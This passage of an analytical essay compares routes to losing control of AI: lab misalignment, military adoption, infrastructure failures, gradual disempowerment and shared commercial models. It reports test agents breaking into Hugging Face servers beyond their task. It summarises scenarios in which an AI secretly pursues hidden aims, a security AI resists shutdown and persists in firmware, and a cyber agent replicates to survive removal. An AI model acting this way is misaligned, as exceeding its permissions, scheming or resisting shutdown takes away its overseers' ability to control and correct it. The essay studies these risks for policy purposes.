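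But the harm was small partly because the agents were only looking for answers to a test. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents' ability to break into company servers would have been just as useful for stealing money or disabling a service, though nobody knows whether a model with those aims would have got as far undetected.

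OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. It also ran simulated tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none, which suggests that training can greatly reduce such behaviour. The results don't show that the improvement will last, though, and later in September OpenAI halted the release of an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of concerns about unauthorised behaviour.

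A civilian lab also has no missiles, so its models would have to do harm through computer networks, by manipulating people or by helping someone make a weapon. This gives the public real protection against today's models, though some argue that a capable enough AI could acquire weapons anyway. That protection weakens when armed forces adopt the same models quickly, as the Pentagon's 30-day rule encourages.

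### When the lab fails first

*AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, is the best-known story in which people lose control of AI in a lab before the military becomes involved. A fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI agents to speed up its own research. One of them, Agent-4, becomes better at AI research than any human and secretly pursues its own aims. Staff find evidence of this, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

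In one ending, the committee continues because a Chinese rival is close behind. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's aims instead of those of its makers. The government trusts the successor and uses it widely, including in the armed forces, and the successor eventually kills almost everyone. In the other ending, the committee slows down, researchers build models whose reasoning people can follow, and humans stay in control.

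The story supports ranking labs first because the decisive mistake happens before the AI has any weapons. The system's aims are already wrong when the military receives it, and military testers are unlikely to find a flaw its developers missed.

But the committee's vote doesn't make the loss of control permanent, because people could still shut down the data centres, at great expense. They lose that option when governments and companies give factories, robots and weapons to the AI. In Apollo Research's terms, the failure in the lab might be a bounded loss of control, which later deployment turns into a strict one. Refusing to give such a system military access would then be a second chance to prevent the catastrophe.

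The lab may still be the better place to intervene, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a lab unknowingly produces a dangerously misaligned model. Such a model has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe through military access and a 20 per cent chance of causing one another way, such as by a cyberattack. The total risk is 1 per cent. Halving the military risk reduces the total to 0.7 per cent, but halving the chance that the lab produces the model reduces it to 0.5 per cent, because this lowers the risk from every route. The advantage would disappear if military access were much easier to control than misalignment, and it may well be.

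The events of 2026 fit the scenario only in part. In the scenario, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress about 50 per cent faster in early 2026. METR's estimate implies that AI alone made Anthropic's progress about 1.8 times as fast by October. The figures are only loosely comparable, because METR measured overall gains on benchmarks rather than algorithmic progress. OpenAI's responders also let a test continue after a warning, as the fictional committee does, but they hadn't understood how serious it was.

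Other parts of the story have not happened. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no long-term plan, sometimes got in each other's way, and left written reasoning that investigators could read. People still direct research at Anthropic. Both companies also stopped some of their work to their own disadvantage, which is evidence against the assumption that competition will always make a lab continue, though the longest pause so far lasted only weeks.

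## Could failures in power grids and other critical infrastructure be as serious?

Both sides of the dispute about military AI use critical infrastructure as evidence. Stix and colleagues group it with the military as a high-stakes setting, and someone who worries about weapons can easily worry about dams and power stations too. But civilians run most of these systems. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues warn that the risks grow as AI becomes embedded in essential services. Someone who thinks military AI gets too much attention can read this as proof that the greatest exposure is civilian.

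Losing control of AI elsewhere can also harm a power grid, for example if a foreign army's cyberweapon escapes and shuts down a utility.

### How AI gets into a control room

Industrial control systems are the sensors and computers that open valves, start pumps and switch electrical circuits. They have long run automatically. Grid software, for example, has adjusted the output of power stations every few seconds for decades, but it follows fixed rules that engineers can read. AI adds software that learned its behaviour from data, and this software can play three roles.

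The first is forecasting. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* describes detailed weather models that help utilities decide which branches to cut before a storm and where to station repair crews. A forecasting tool doesn't need a connection to the equipment, so a single mistake may only send a crew to the wrong town. Forecasts can still do harm if every utility in a region buys the same model, because the utilities would all underestimate demand on the same cold night.

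The second is advice to operators. CSIS notes that getting more capacity out of existing equipment costs less than building more. Software can help by recalculating a power line's limit as the weather changes, since wind cools the wire and lets it carry more current. The software can't switch anything, but an operator who trusts a wrong limit may overload the line.

The third is direct control, in which the software changes the settings itself. In 2018 Google let an AI run the cooling in some of its data centres, after about two years of using a similar system only for advice. The AI chose new settings every five minutes, the local control system checked them against safety limits, and staff could take over at any time. In 2022 two Japanese companies, Yokogawa and JSR, let an AI run part of a chemical plant for 35 days.

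| Role | Access | Permissions | Last chance to catch an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Weather and demand data | None over equipment | Planners, hours or days ahead |
| Advice | Live data from the equipment | Recommends settings | The operator, before acting |
| Direct control | Live data and the controls | Changes settings within limits | Automatic limits, then the operator |

### From a bad setting to a hospital without power

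An example with invented numbers shows how a wrong control action can spread. Suppose three identical power lines bring electricity to a region that uses 6,000 megawatts (MW), and each line can safely carry 1,000 MW. Grid operators generally plan to survive the sudden loss of any one line, so the three lines together should carry at most 2,000 MW, which two could handle.

An AI system with direct control of a power grid calculates that strong wind will raise the limit on each of three transmission lines to 1,200 MW. It turns down some local power stations and imports 2,400 MW of cheaper electricity over the lines. Then the wind drops, and each line's true limit falls back to 1,000 MW. Each line carries 800 MW, so nothing looks wrong.

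A tree falls on one of three lines, and a protective switch disconnects it. The other two lines now carry 1,200 MW each, which is 20 per cent too much. They heat up and sag, and minutes later one of them touches a branch and switches off. The last line now has to carry 2,400 MW and disconnects within seconds.

The region has now lost 40 per cent of its supply. Automatic equipment cuts off blocks of customers to bring demand back in line with supply, but utilities in North America typically design it for a shortfall of about 25 per cent. The remaining power stations disconnect to avoid damage, and the whole region loses power.

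A blackout becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts, because the services that depend on electricity fail at different speeds. Water pressure falls when the pumps stop, while phone masts may run on batteries for a few hours. Hospitals start diesel generators, often with enough fuel for a few days, but most filling stations can't pump fuel without electricity, and tanker drivers can't arrange deliveries by phone once the masts fail.

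People have several opportunities to break this chain:

- Before anything goes wrong, engineers can forbid the AI to import more than 2,000 MW, whatever it calculates. This is the cheapest place to intervene.
- After the first line fails, operators can deliberately cut off 400 MW of customers, a fifteenth of the region, which brings the other two lines back to 1,000 MW each. They have only minutes, and they need to know the true limit. If their screens show the AI's figure of 1,200 MW, the lines will look full but safe. The Ohio operators in the 2003 blackout, whose alarms had failed, didn't act for the same reason.
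- After the second line fails, nobody is fast enough, and only automatic equipment can help.
- Once the region is dark, people can restart the grid from power stations that need no outside electricity, and send fuel to hospitals first.

In February 2021, the Texas power grid came close to total collapse, without any AI involved. As power stations froze, grid operators cut off power to millions of homes and prevented the collapse with less than five minutes to spare. Some of the cuts hit equipment that supplied gas to power stations, which made the shortage worse.

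### RAND's scenarios for 2028

Kalra and Boudreaux published several scenarios in July 2025. The military one ends with skirmishes in Asia that nobody fully controls. Two others concern infrastructure and take place mostly in 2027 and 2028.

In the electricity scenario, AI systems that aim only to optimise energy use run out of easy savings, and blackouts become longer and more frequent. People buy batteries, which increases demand. The AI systems respond by taking control of power stations and slowing battery production, and by 2028 some of them block human intervention entirely. They target military bases as inefficient users, and China threatens to intervene. Countries then remove AI from their infrastructure, but public services get worse and unrest grows.

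The scenario requires AI systems to have influence over power stations and battery factories, which different companies own, and staff to be unable to run the equipment by hand. It also requires governments to tolerate worsening blackouts for a long time before they remove the cause.

*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues, 2025) gives limited support to one part of the story. It uses game theory to study an electricity grid in which a growing number of participants use AI. The grid could become less efficient if enough participants used AI, nobody limited the actions it could take, and clearly inefficient decisions were possible. That is a much milder outcome than machines seizing power stations, and the study is a RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed. The result suggests that limiting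 what each system may do would prevent much of the trouble.

In the other infrastructure scenario, "CyberChain Reaction", an AI security product locks administrators out of critical systems. The product greatly reduces cyberattacks, and by 2027 organisations in many sectors depend on it. In 2028 it pursues perfect security, treats slow human decisions as a risk, and responds to shutdown attempts by taking away more of the administrators' access. Copies in backups and firmware, the software built into hardware, survive attempts to remove it, and the United States has to ask other countries for aid.

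This premise is more plausible, because security software does need the power to block users and change settings on every machine. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights, hospitals postponed operations, and technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time. The software had simply malfunctioned, and it didn't resist removal. The scenario's assumption that the AI could hide in firmware across many kinds of equipment while defenders were looking for it is harder to accept.

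Stix and colleagues class both scenarios as bounded losses of control, but their cost estimates are very rough. For the electricity scenario, they assumed that 5 to 15 per cent of demand in the EU and the United States would go unmet for three months, and valued each missing megawatt-hour at $10,000 to $15,000. Those values come from a Texas study and apply to outages of 8 to 16 hours. In the third month of blackouts, the cost per hour might be higher because supplies have run out, or lower because people have adapted. For the security scenario, the high estimate is about 20 times the low one.

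The scenarios are not forecasts either. RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, which launched the series, treats AI that matches or exceeds human abilities as a credible possibility, on the grounds that being unprepared for it would be an unacceptable risk. That is a good reason to write such scenarios, but it doesn't make any one of them likely.

### Cyberweapons that escape from an army

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that the most neglected danger starts in a military programme and harms civilians. They define a military AI cyber agent as a system that plans and carries out cyberattacks without human help. They think a single rogue drone is more like an industrial accident than a catastrophe, because it soon runs out of fuel and ammunition. A rogue cyber agent needs neither and can copy itself.

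Their argument has three steps. First, they divide a cyberattack into seven stages, from researching the target to achieving the attacker's goal, and find that AI tools can already do the first six with little or no help. The remaining work is mostly combining the tools. Second, states have reasons to build agents that can carry out such attacks and to use them against electricity, fuel and water systems, because threatening these services is a powerful way to coerce an enemy. A small state without nuclear weapons might also want a "cyber dead hand" that retaliates automatically if its leaders die. Rivalry would then push states to field agents before testing them fully. Third, an escaped agent could spread pieces of itself across many networks and rebuild whatever defenders removed.

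The first step is much stronger now than in mid-2025, when they found no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent and called autonomous planning the weakest link. A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and kept attacking for days without human direction. OpenAI is a civilian company and was testing the agents, so the danger doesn't depend on a military programme.

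The evidence for the second step is mixed. A threat is useful only if the government can hold it back, so an agent that might attack at any moment is a poor bargaining tool. A dead hand deters only enemies who know about it, yet Dubber and Lazar point out elsewhere that revealing a software flaw destroys its value to the attacker. A state would have to advertise the weapon while hiding how it works, which is possible but awkward. But states have released cyberweapons they couldn't steer. Russian military hackers aimed the NotPetya program at Ukraine in 2017, and it spread around the world and hit Rosneft, Russia's own state oil company.

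Breaking into a network also doesn't by itself cause physical harm. In Dubber and Lazar's worked example, an agent wipes an electoral commission's servers eight days before a vote, which is serious but injures nobody. They expect cyber agents to be less fragile than robots because network traffic follows strict formats that software can easily read. The traffic is easy to read, but an agent can't tell from a command to open a valve what is behind the valve or whether opening it would be dangerous. For that, attackers usually need detailed knowledge of the particular plant.

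With that knowledge, attackers can use software to wreck machines. In a 2007 test, US government engineers destroyed a large diesel generator by sending commands that switched its connection to the grid off and on at the wrong moments. Attackers can also stop a service without reaching its controls. In 2021, criminals infected the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast, and the company shut down the pipeline for about five days as a precaution.

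The third step, that an escaped agent could be almost impossible to remove, depends on how many copies it makes. Suppose that an agent consists of ten pieces, that it needs at least one copy of each to work, and that defenders clean nine in ten infected computers at random. If there are three copies of each piece, the chance that a complete set survives is

(1 − 0.9^3)^10 ≈ 0.000002

With 50 copies of each piece, the chance is

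(1 − 0.9^50)^10 ≈ 0.95

So an agent on 30 computers would almost certainly be gone, while one on 500 would probably survive. The calculation overstates the agent's chances in one way, because defenders who find the flaw it uses can often fix it everywhere at once.

The parts of an agent spread across distant computers also have to work together. Dubber and Lazar list thefts of hundreds of gigabytes that nobody noticed in time, in response to the objection that copying a large model would be too conspicuous. But storing a model is much easier than running it, and they accept that delays between the computers would make the agent slower and easier to notice. They expect engineers to solve this within a few years if a well-funded state wants them to. That seems reasonable for a slow agent that runs only occasionally, but less so for one that has to act faster than human defenders.

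Dubber and Lazar don't think a ban would work, because cyberweapons are cheap, easy to deny and hard to inspect, and because code leaks more easily than uranium. They also say a ban might make defenders complacent. That argument is weak, since governments have banned biological weapons and still fund vaccines. Their other reasons are much stronger and support their priorities of keeping such agents out of the hands of other groups, researching defences, and making infrastructure easier to run without computers.

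If an army's AI agent escaped and cut off a city's water, this military loss of control would kill civilians. The water company would need the same protection no matter who had built the agent.

### What governments tell operators

In January 2024, Arciniegas Rueda, van Soest and Park reported in *The Promise and Peril of AI in the Power Grid* that they could find no AI policies or principles written specifically for the electricity sector. In December 2025, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies and their partners in several other countries published joint principles for using AI in industrial systems in general. Under these principles, operators should understand what AI can get wrong before installing it, keep people responsible for important decisions, and design systems that fail safely. The agencies prefer that equipment send data out to the AI without giving the AI a permanent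 way back in. They also advise strongly against letting language models make safety decisions.

Under this advice, the line-rating AI could have recommended importing 2,400 MW but could not have carried out the import. The principles are voluntary, so a utility under pressure to cut costs can ignore them. EU law goes further by classing AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas or water, but the resulting duties have not yet taken effect.

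There appears to be no public count of how many utilities let AI operate equipment without approval. *The use of AI for improving energy security* (van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues, 2024) recommends that energy companies notify regulators before deploying AI. Requiring this notice would give regulators a count at little cost. Without one, neither side of the debate can show whether infrastructure is already heavily exposed or whether most of its AI still only forecasts the weather.

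Much of the best protection has little to do with AI. Dubber and Lazar recommend dividing networks into separate parts, keeping manual controls, and storing critical records offline, which they admit experts have advised for years. Operators often don't take these steps because of the expense or because they trust their existing defences. In his framework for managing loss-of-control incidents, Gruetzemacher (2026) likewise treats preparing infrastructure beforehand as a necessary complement to containing the AI.

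Manual control helped Ukraine recover from a cyberattack on its power grid in December 2015. Hackers took over the computers of three electricity companies and opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They also locked staff out of their accounts and damaged the firmware of some equipment, much as the AI does in the CyberChain scenario. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand, and restored service within about six hours. A utility without manual switches, or without staff who knew how to use them, would have taken much longer.

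### Outages end, but long ones kill

Most blackouts are far easier to recover from than a war. On 28 April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds, and most customers had it back by the next morning. Usually, no one is attacking the repair crews, and neighbouring countries want to help.

Longer outages kill many more people. Texas officially attributed 246 deaths to the 2021 storm, many of them from cold in homes without heating. After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in 2017, parts of the island had no electricity for most of a year, and the government accepted an estimate of 2,975 extra deaths in about six months.

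Stix and colleagues' high estimate for the CyberChain scenario imagines the whole United States suffering as Puerto Rico did. Applying the same scaling to deaths gives a rough idea of the human cost:

2,975 / 3.3 million × 340 million ≈ 300,000

That is more than the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami killed. Dubber and Lazar use Posner's definition of catastrophe, and Posner puts the tsunami at the lower end of his scale. The same toll is about a thousandth of the 285 million deaths expected under the 1962 nuclear war plan.

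The estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. Hurricane Maria destroyed power lines, roads and houses, while an AI that opened circuit breakers would leave most of the equipment intact. But Puerto Rico received supplies and crews from the mainland, and a country that lost power everywhere at once would have no unaffected region to send them. If the AI also wrecked large transformers, which can take years to replace, the outage could last longer than the one after Maria.

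The worst infrastructure failure would therefore be less severe than the worst case for nuclear forces, but a national failure lasting months could kill as many people as a large conventional war. Short failures are much more likely, but they are much less deadly because people still have generators, fuel and food in the first hours.

A blackout is also recoverable only if governments understand what caused it. A state that loses its power grid during a crisis may blame its enemy, as China blames the United States in the electricity scenario, and retaliate before engineers find the faulty software. Repair crews would then be working in a war. Ukraine's have done so since 2022, and Russia has repeatedly bombed the equipment they fixed.

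## Could control be lost gradually across the whole economy?

Some researchers worry that people could gradually lose their influence over society as AI takes over their work. Unlike a blackout, which everyone notices and engineers can usually trace to a particular line or program, this loss of control would have no such starting point.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that control could be lost gradually across the whole economy. It argues that large institutions serve people partly because people deliberately control them, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions have always needed people. A company that treats its staff badly enough loses them, and a government that ruins its citizens has nobody to tax or recruit. If AI could do nearly all the work people do for them more cheaply, institutions could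 neglect people without much harm to themselves. This could happen without anyone intending it or any AI system rebelling.

The argument assumes that AI will eventually outperform people at almost every job. Earlier machines replaced some kinds of work and made others more valuable, so employers still needed people.

### Two earlier versions

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a similar scenario in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning is better at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly, such as profit or fewer reported crimes, than at pursuing what they really care about, such as being safe. If a police force rewarded an AI system for reducing reported crime, the system might learn to discourage people from reporting it. People would notice and fix such problems for a while, until the fixes became too complicated to manage without more AI of the same kind.

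Christiano also described a more violent ending. Some AI systems might seek influence for its own sake, and they would do well in training because that is a good way to gain influence. They would behave until a shock, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, made it impossible for people to recover.

Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, blamed competition. In his story, companies adopt AI management software, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other. Their goods are so cheap that regulators can't show harm to anyone, but eventually the companies use up farmland and water that people need to survive. Critch retold the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with governments demanding better reports from the companies. The ending stayed the same,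 because countries with looser rules grew faster and the others gave way. Correcting one company's software would therefore not prevent this outcome.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a haulage company makes a profit of 5 per cent of its revenue and spends another 3 per cent on staff who check its AI's decisions. A rival drops the checks, cuts its prices by 2 per cent, and loses 0.5 per cent to extra mistakes. The rival now makes about 5.5 per cent. If the first company matches the price but keeps its checks, it makes about 3 per cent. Its owners would then have good reason to drop the checks too, even if every owner in the industry would prefer that all companies kept them.

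Christiano doubted part of Critch's story, asking why an AI that served its company's shareholders would stop benefiting them. Critch replied that boards would tell their AI managers to consult them less often, because slow approvals lose business, and that each such concession would weaken the board's control a little. This plausibly explains how owners could lose touch with their companies. It is less convincing as a route to extinction, because an AI that served its board even moderately well would presumably warn the board if food was running out.

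### How the economy, culture and politics weaken each other

Kulveit and colleagues examine three systems, including the economy, where people have influence because companies want their labour and money. If AI does most of the work, wages shrink as a share of income, and companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

Cultural ideas have so far needed people to spread them, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out. AI systems that write, recommend and converse could spread ideas without needing people. Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is sceptical of the overall thesis but considers this a great point.

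*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that gradual loss of control starts in culture, because people's values shape how they govern everything else. Its claim that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections is too confident. During the 2020 US election, researchers replaced the algorithmic feeds of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months and found no detectable effect on political polarisation.

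The evidence about chatbots is more direct. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for exchanges that could leave users with false beliefs, with value judgments that weren't their own, or acting against their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common on personal subjects such as relationships. Users rated the riskier conversations more highly, so a company that trained its models on user approval could make the problem worse. Because the study measured the potential for harm, it can't show how many people were worse off.

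Governments listen to citizens partly because they need their taxes and cooperation. In the 2024 fiscal year, individual income and payroll taxes supplied about 84 per cent of US federal revenue. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a future state that lives on AI revenue to one that lives on oil. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about the last two. Saudi Arabia and Oman spend oil money on public services but give their citizens little political power. They illustrate the paper's thesis better because they show that people can be fairly comfortable without having much influence. Norway, however, was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

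Each system can weaken human control of the others. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying and media. Voters who get their news and advice from those companies' products may ask for less regulation, and a government that depends on the companies' taxes also has a reason not to regulate them. With less regulation, the companies can automate faster and become even richer.

If AI weakens several social systems at once, they become less able to correct one another, as they often do now. In nineteenth-century Britain, campaigners publicised the conditions of children in mines and factories, and Parliament restricted child labour over the objections of many owners. Suppose that markets, public opinion and the law each have a 20 per cent chance of failing to correct a harmful trend. If they fail independently, all three fail 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2^3). If AI has weakened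 all three in the same way, they could fail together almost 20 per cent of the time.

### Nothing to switch off

A crew can switch off a missile battery and a lab can stop a training run, whereas gradual disempowerment would consist of millions of separate decisions by companies, officials and households, most of them sensible. A government could still ban or restrict AI, but it would have to do so across the whole economy and against the wishes of many people who benefit from the technology.

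It would also be hard to say when people had lost control. Christiano thinks people may never agree that things have gone wrong, partly because many of them really would be getting richer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Depending on AI isn't enough. Cities depend completely on electricity, but voters can still influence how utilities generate it. This condition is sensible, but people might find out that it had been met only by trying to change course and failing.

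The thesis fits some definitions of loss of control better than others. The European and international definitions concern AI systems that people can't control, but here each system might obey its owner throughout. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals and achieve them. They think the idea is close to what they mean by losing control, because people can lose that ability without any AI gaining it. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their review because of its "uncertain nature". That is reasonable for a method that relies on concrete scenarios with estimated costs, but it means their list of high-stakes settings isn't evidence that the wider economy is safer.

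### How fast are companies adopting AI?

In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). At that rate, half of American firms would be using it by about 2031. But the survey counts a firm that uses a chatbot to write emails the same as one that lets AI set its prices, so it provides little evidence about whether people or AI make the decisions.

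Large companies are further ahead. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. A company can use many agents and still require a person to approve what they do. Even at Anthropic, people supervised the research that Claude led.

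These figures support the objection that adoption is slow, but we would also expect them in the early years of gradual disempowerment, so they can't settle the matter. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, warns that "gradual" may mean only a few years once AI is far more capable than people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a better objection, that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stays worse than people at a large share of jobs, employers and governments will continue to need people, and most of the argument for gradual disempowerment fails.

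### Could people correct course?

Davidson asks why people couldn't fix the problems as they emerged. He thinks gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misalignment or from a small group seizing power. His estimate is a personal judgment from rough notes he wrote in a couple of days, but his question is a good one. People would have years to respond, and many democratic governments have broken up monopolies and regulated dangerous industries.

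Retired people also show that influence doesn't require work. Most pensioners produce little for the market, yet politicians try hard to please them because they vote. A counterargument is that a vote works only if officials, judges and police carry out the result, and until now those have been people who have parents and expect to grow old themselves. If AI systems did most of that work, elections might continue but have less effect. This hasn't happened in a modern democracy, so it is hard to say how much protection elections would lose.

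Ownership is another possible safeguard, because whoever owns the AI could still decide what to do with the profits. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, proposes companies run by AI agents but owned by people. It responds to the worry about disempowerment partly by arguing that the returns from automation will go somewhere regardless of the law, and that an owner has little reason to let an AI spend the company's money on its own aims. It says that other kinds of disempowerment require political safeguards.

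David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, replied to the ownership argument in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He said the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. His example shows that owning the old sources of wealth doesn't guarantee a share of the new ones, but it is a weaker argument about people who own the AI itself. The Marquesses of Bute, who owned coalfields in south Wales and built the docks at Cardiff, became one of the richest families in Britain. Most people own no shares in AI companies, though, so ownership might protect only a few thousand families.

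That outcome would be extreme inequality, and some critics think the thesis describes nothing more. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests the real danger may be capitalism rather than AI, and quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that rich people will use AI to replace workers. It also notes that many economists expect new jobs to replace the lost ones, as they did after the Industrial Revolution.

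The difference between inequality and loss of control is whether the owners could change course. If a hundred billionaires could agree to slow automation down and share the proceeds, most people would have lost power to other people. But nobody would be in control, including the rich, if any owner who tried this would lose the company to faster rivals. Critch's story describes the second case. In real markets, owners rarely lose their companies that quickly, and many family firms have survived for generations without maximising profit. So inequality seems the more likely result at first, though it could lead to a wider loss of control if competition became much fiercer.

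### Soldiers who can refuse

Armed forces matter to this thesis even if no weapon malfunctions. Rulers have needed people to fight for them, which gave those people bargaining power. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to almost all men over 21, partly because many who had fought in the First World War didn't have it. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, after campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight in Vietnam was old enough to vote.

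Soldiers can also refuse to fire. When the Russian government ordered troops to put down protests in Petrograd in 1917, whole regiments joined the protesters, and the tsar abdicated within days. Kulveit and colleagues worry that automated security forces would remove this check, because a government could suppress its people without persuading thousands of others to help. The check has never been reliable, though. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the government found other commanders who would.

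Obedient machines can therefore be dangerous. A robot army that did exactly what its commanders ordered would be as controllable as President Trump's June order on military AI requires, but it could not refuse an unlawful command. Everyone except the commanders would lose some control. This is closer to a small group seizing power, which Davidson considers much more likely than gradual disempowerment.

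Military rivalry also makes it harder to slow automation. Christiano expects a state that restrains it to fall behind economically and militarily. Leaders might therefore keep automating the economy for fear of their neighbours, even if they could see that it was harming their own people.

To take control back by force, people would need armed forces that still followed their orders. In one version of Critch's story, governments can't shut down the automated companies without fighting a civil war against them and the people who depend on them. Christiano imagines military leaders giving an order to a heavily automated force and finding that nothing happens. An army made up mostly of people could at least send engineers to cut the power to a data centre.

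## What changes when armed forces and civilians use the same models?

Armed forces, labs, power grids and offices increasingly share software, which makes them harder to compare. An intelligence analyst, a bank's programmers and an electricity company's planners may all use versions of the same few models, so a flaw from one AI developer's training run can reach all of them.

### How commercial models reach the Pentagon

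The US military's widest access to AI models that civilians also use is through GenAI.mil, a platform that Hegseth launched in December 2025 with Google's Gemini models. OpenAI announced in February that ChatGPT would join it. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* reports that more than 1.3 million people used the platform in its first five months and sent tens of millions of prompts. That is perhaps 15 to 70 prompts each, so much of this use must have been light. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* reports 3 million users, but that is roughly the number of military and civilian staff the platform is meant to serve.

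Fewer companies supply the most secret networks. In May 2026, the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for those networks rose from one to eight. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that made AI deals with the Pentagon that month. Microsoft and Amazon sell other companies' models as well as their own, so the eight suppliers may not provide eight independent models.

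The military's versions may also be nearly as new as the public's, since the 30-day rule pushes suppliers to deliver within a month of release.

### The dispute over Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic refused Hegseth's request to drop two limits on the military's use of Claude, which ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract and turned to OpenAI, as Desmarais (2026) reports in *AI on the battlefield*. In March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally uses for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The designation lets the government stop contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

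Hegseth relied on two laws, which led to two court cases with opposite results. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one.

The Pentagon argues that it can't depend on a supplier that decides which military tasks its product will do. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said on CNBC in November that Anthropic wouldn't allow Claude to be used in battlefield management or weapons development. Those limits are broader than the two that Anthropic says it insisted on, and the public accounts don't show which description is right. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply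 that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives.

The appeals court's reasoning also matters for safety. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court still thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited Claude's past refusals of government tasks, which Anthropic later resolved. The point about training applies equally to OpenAI, Google and every other supplier, because whoever trains a model influences all its copies.

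The designation was still in force in early December. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the judges to refuse. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request appears to be public.

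*“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Michael told CNBC the Pentagon no longer uses Claude for "war activities". Contractors that had built products on Claude face legal risk and disruption. Sharing a model therefore creates a second kind of dependence, because one official's order can take a tool away from many organisations at once, even if the tool works perfectly.

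### Other armed forces

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had built an intelligence tool called ChatBIT from an early version of Meta's Llama. Llama is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and modify it. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but a company has little control over a model once people have copied it. Within days, Meta gave US defence agencies and their contractors permission to use Llama.

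Chinese military interest has since moved to Chinese models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that military tenders and patents mentioned DeepSeek, whose models are also free to download, and that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used it. Tenders and patents show what an army wants, but outsiders don't know how much of this the Chinese military has fielded.

Israel has used American commercial models in war. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that its army's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was almost 200 times higher than in the week before the Hamas attack of October 2023. Intelligence staff used it partly to transcribe and translate intercepted messages, which they could compare with the army's own targeting systems. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit after press reports about mass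 surveillance of Palestinians. Suppliers can therefore enforce limits on a foreign army, at least when the software runs on the suppliers' computers.

If rival armies fine-tuned the same open model to advise their commanders, both might misjudge a crisis in the same direction, and neither would know that the other's model had the same flaw.

### One flaw in several places

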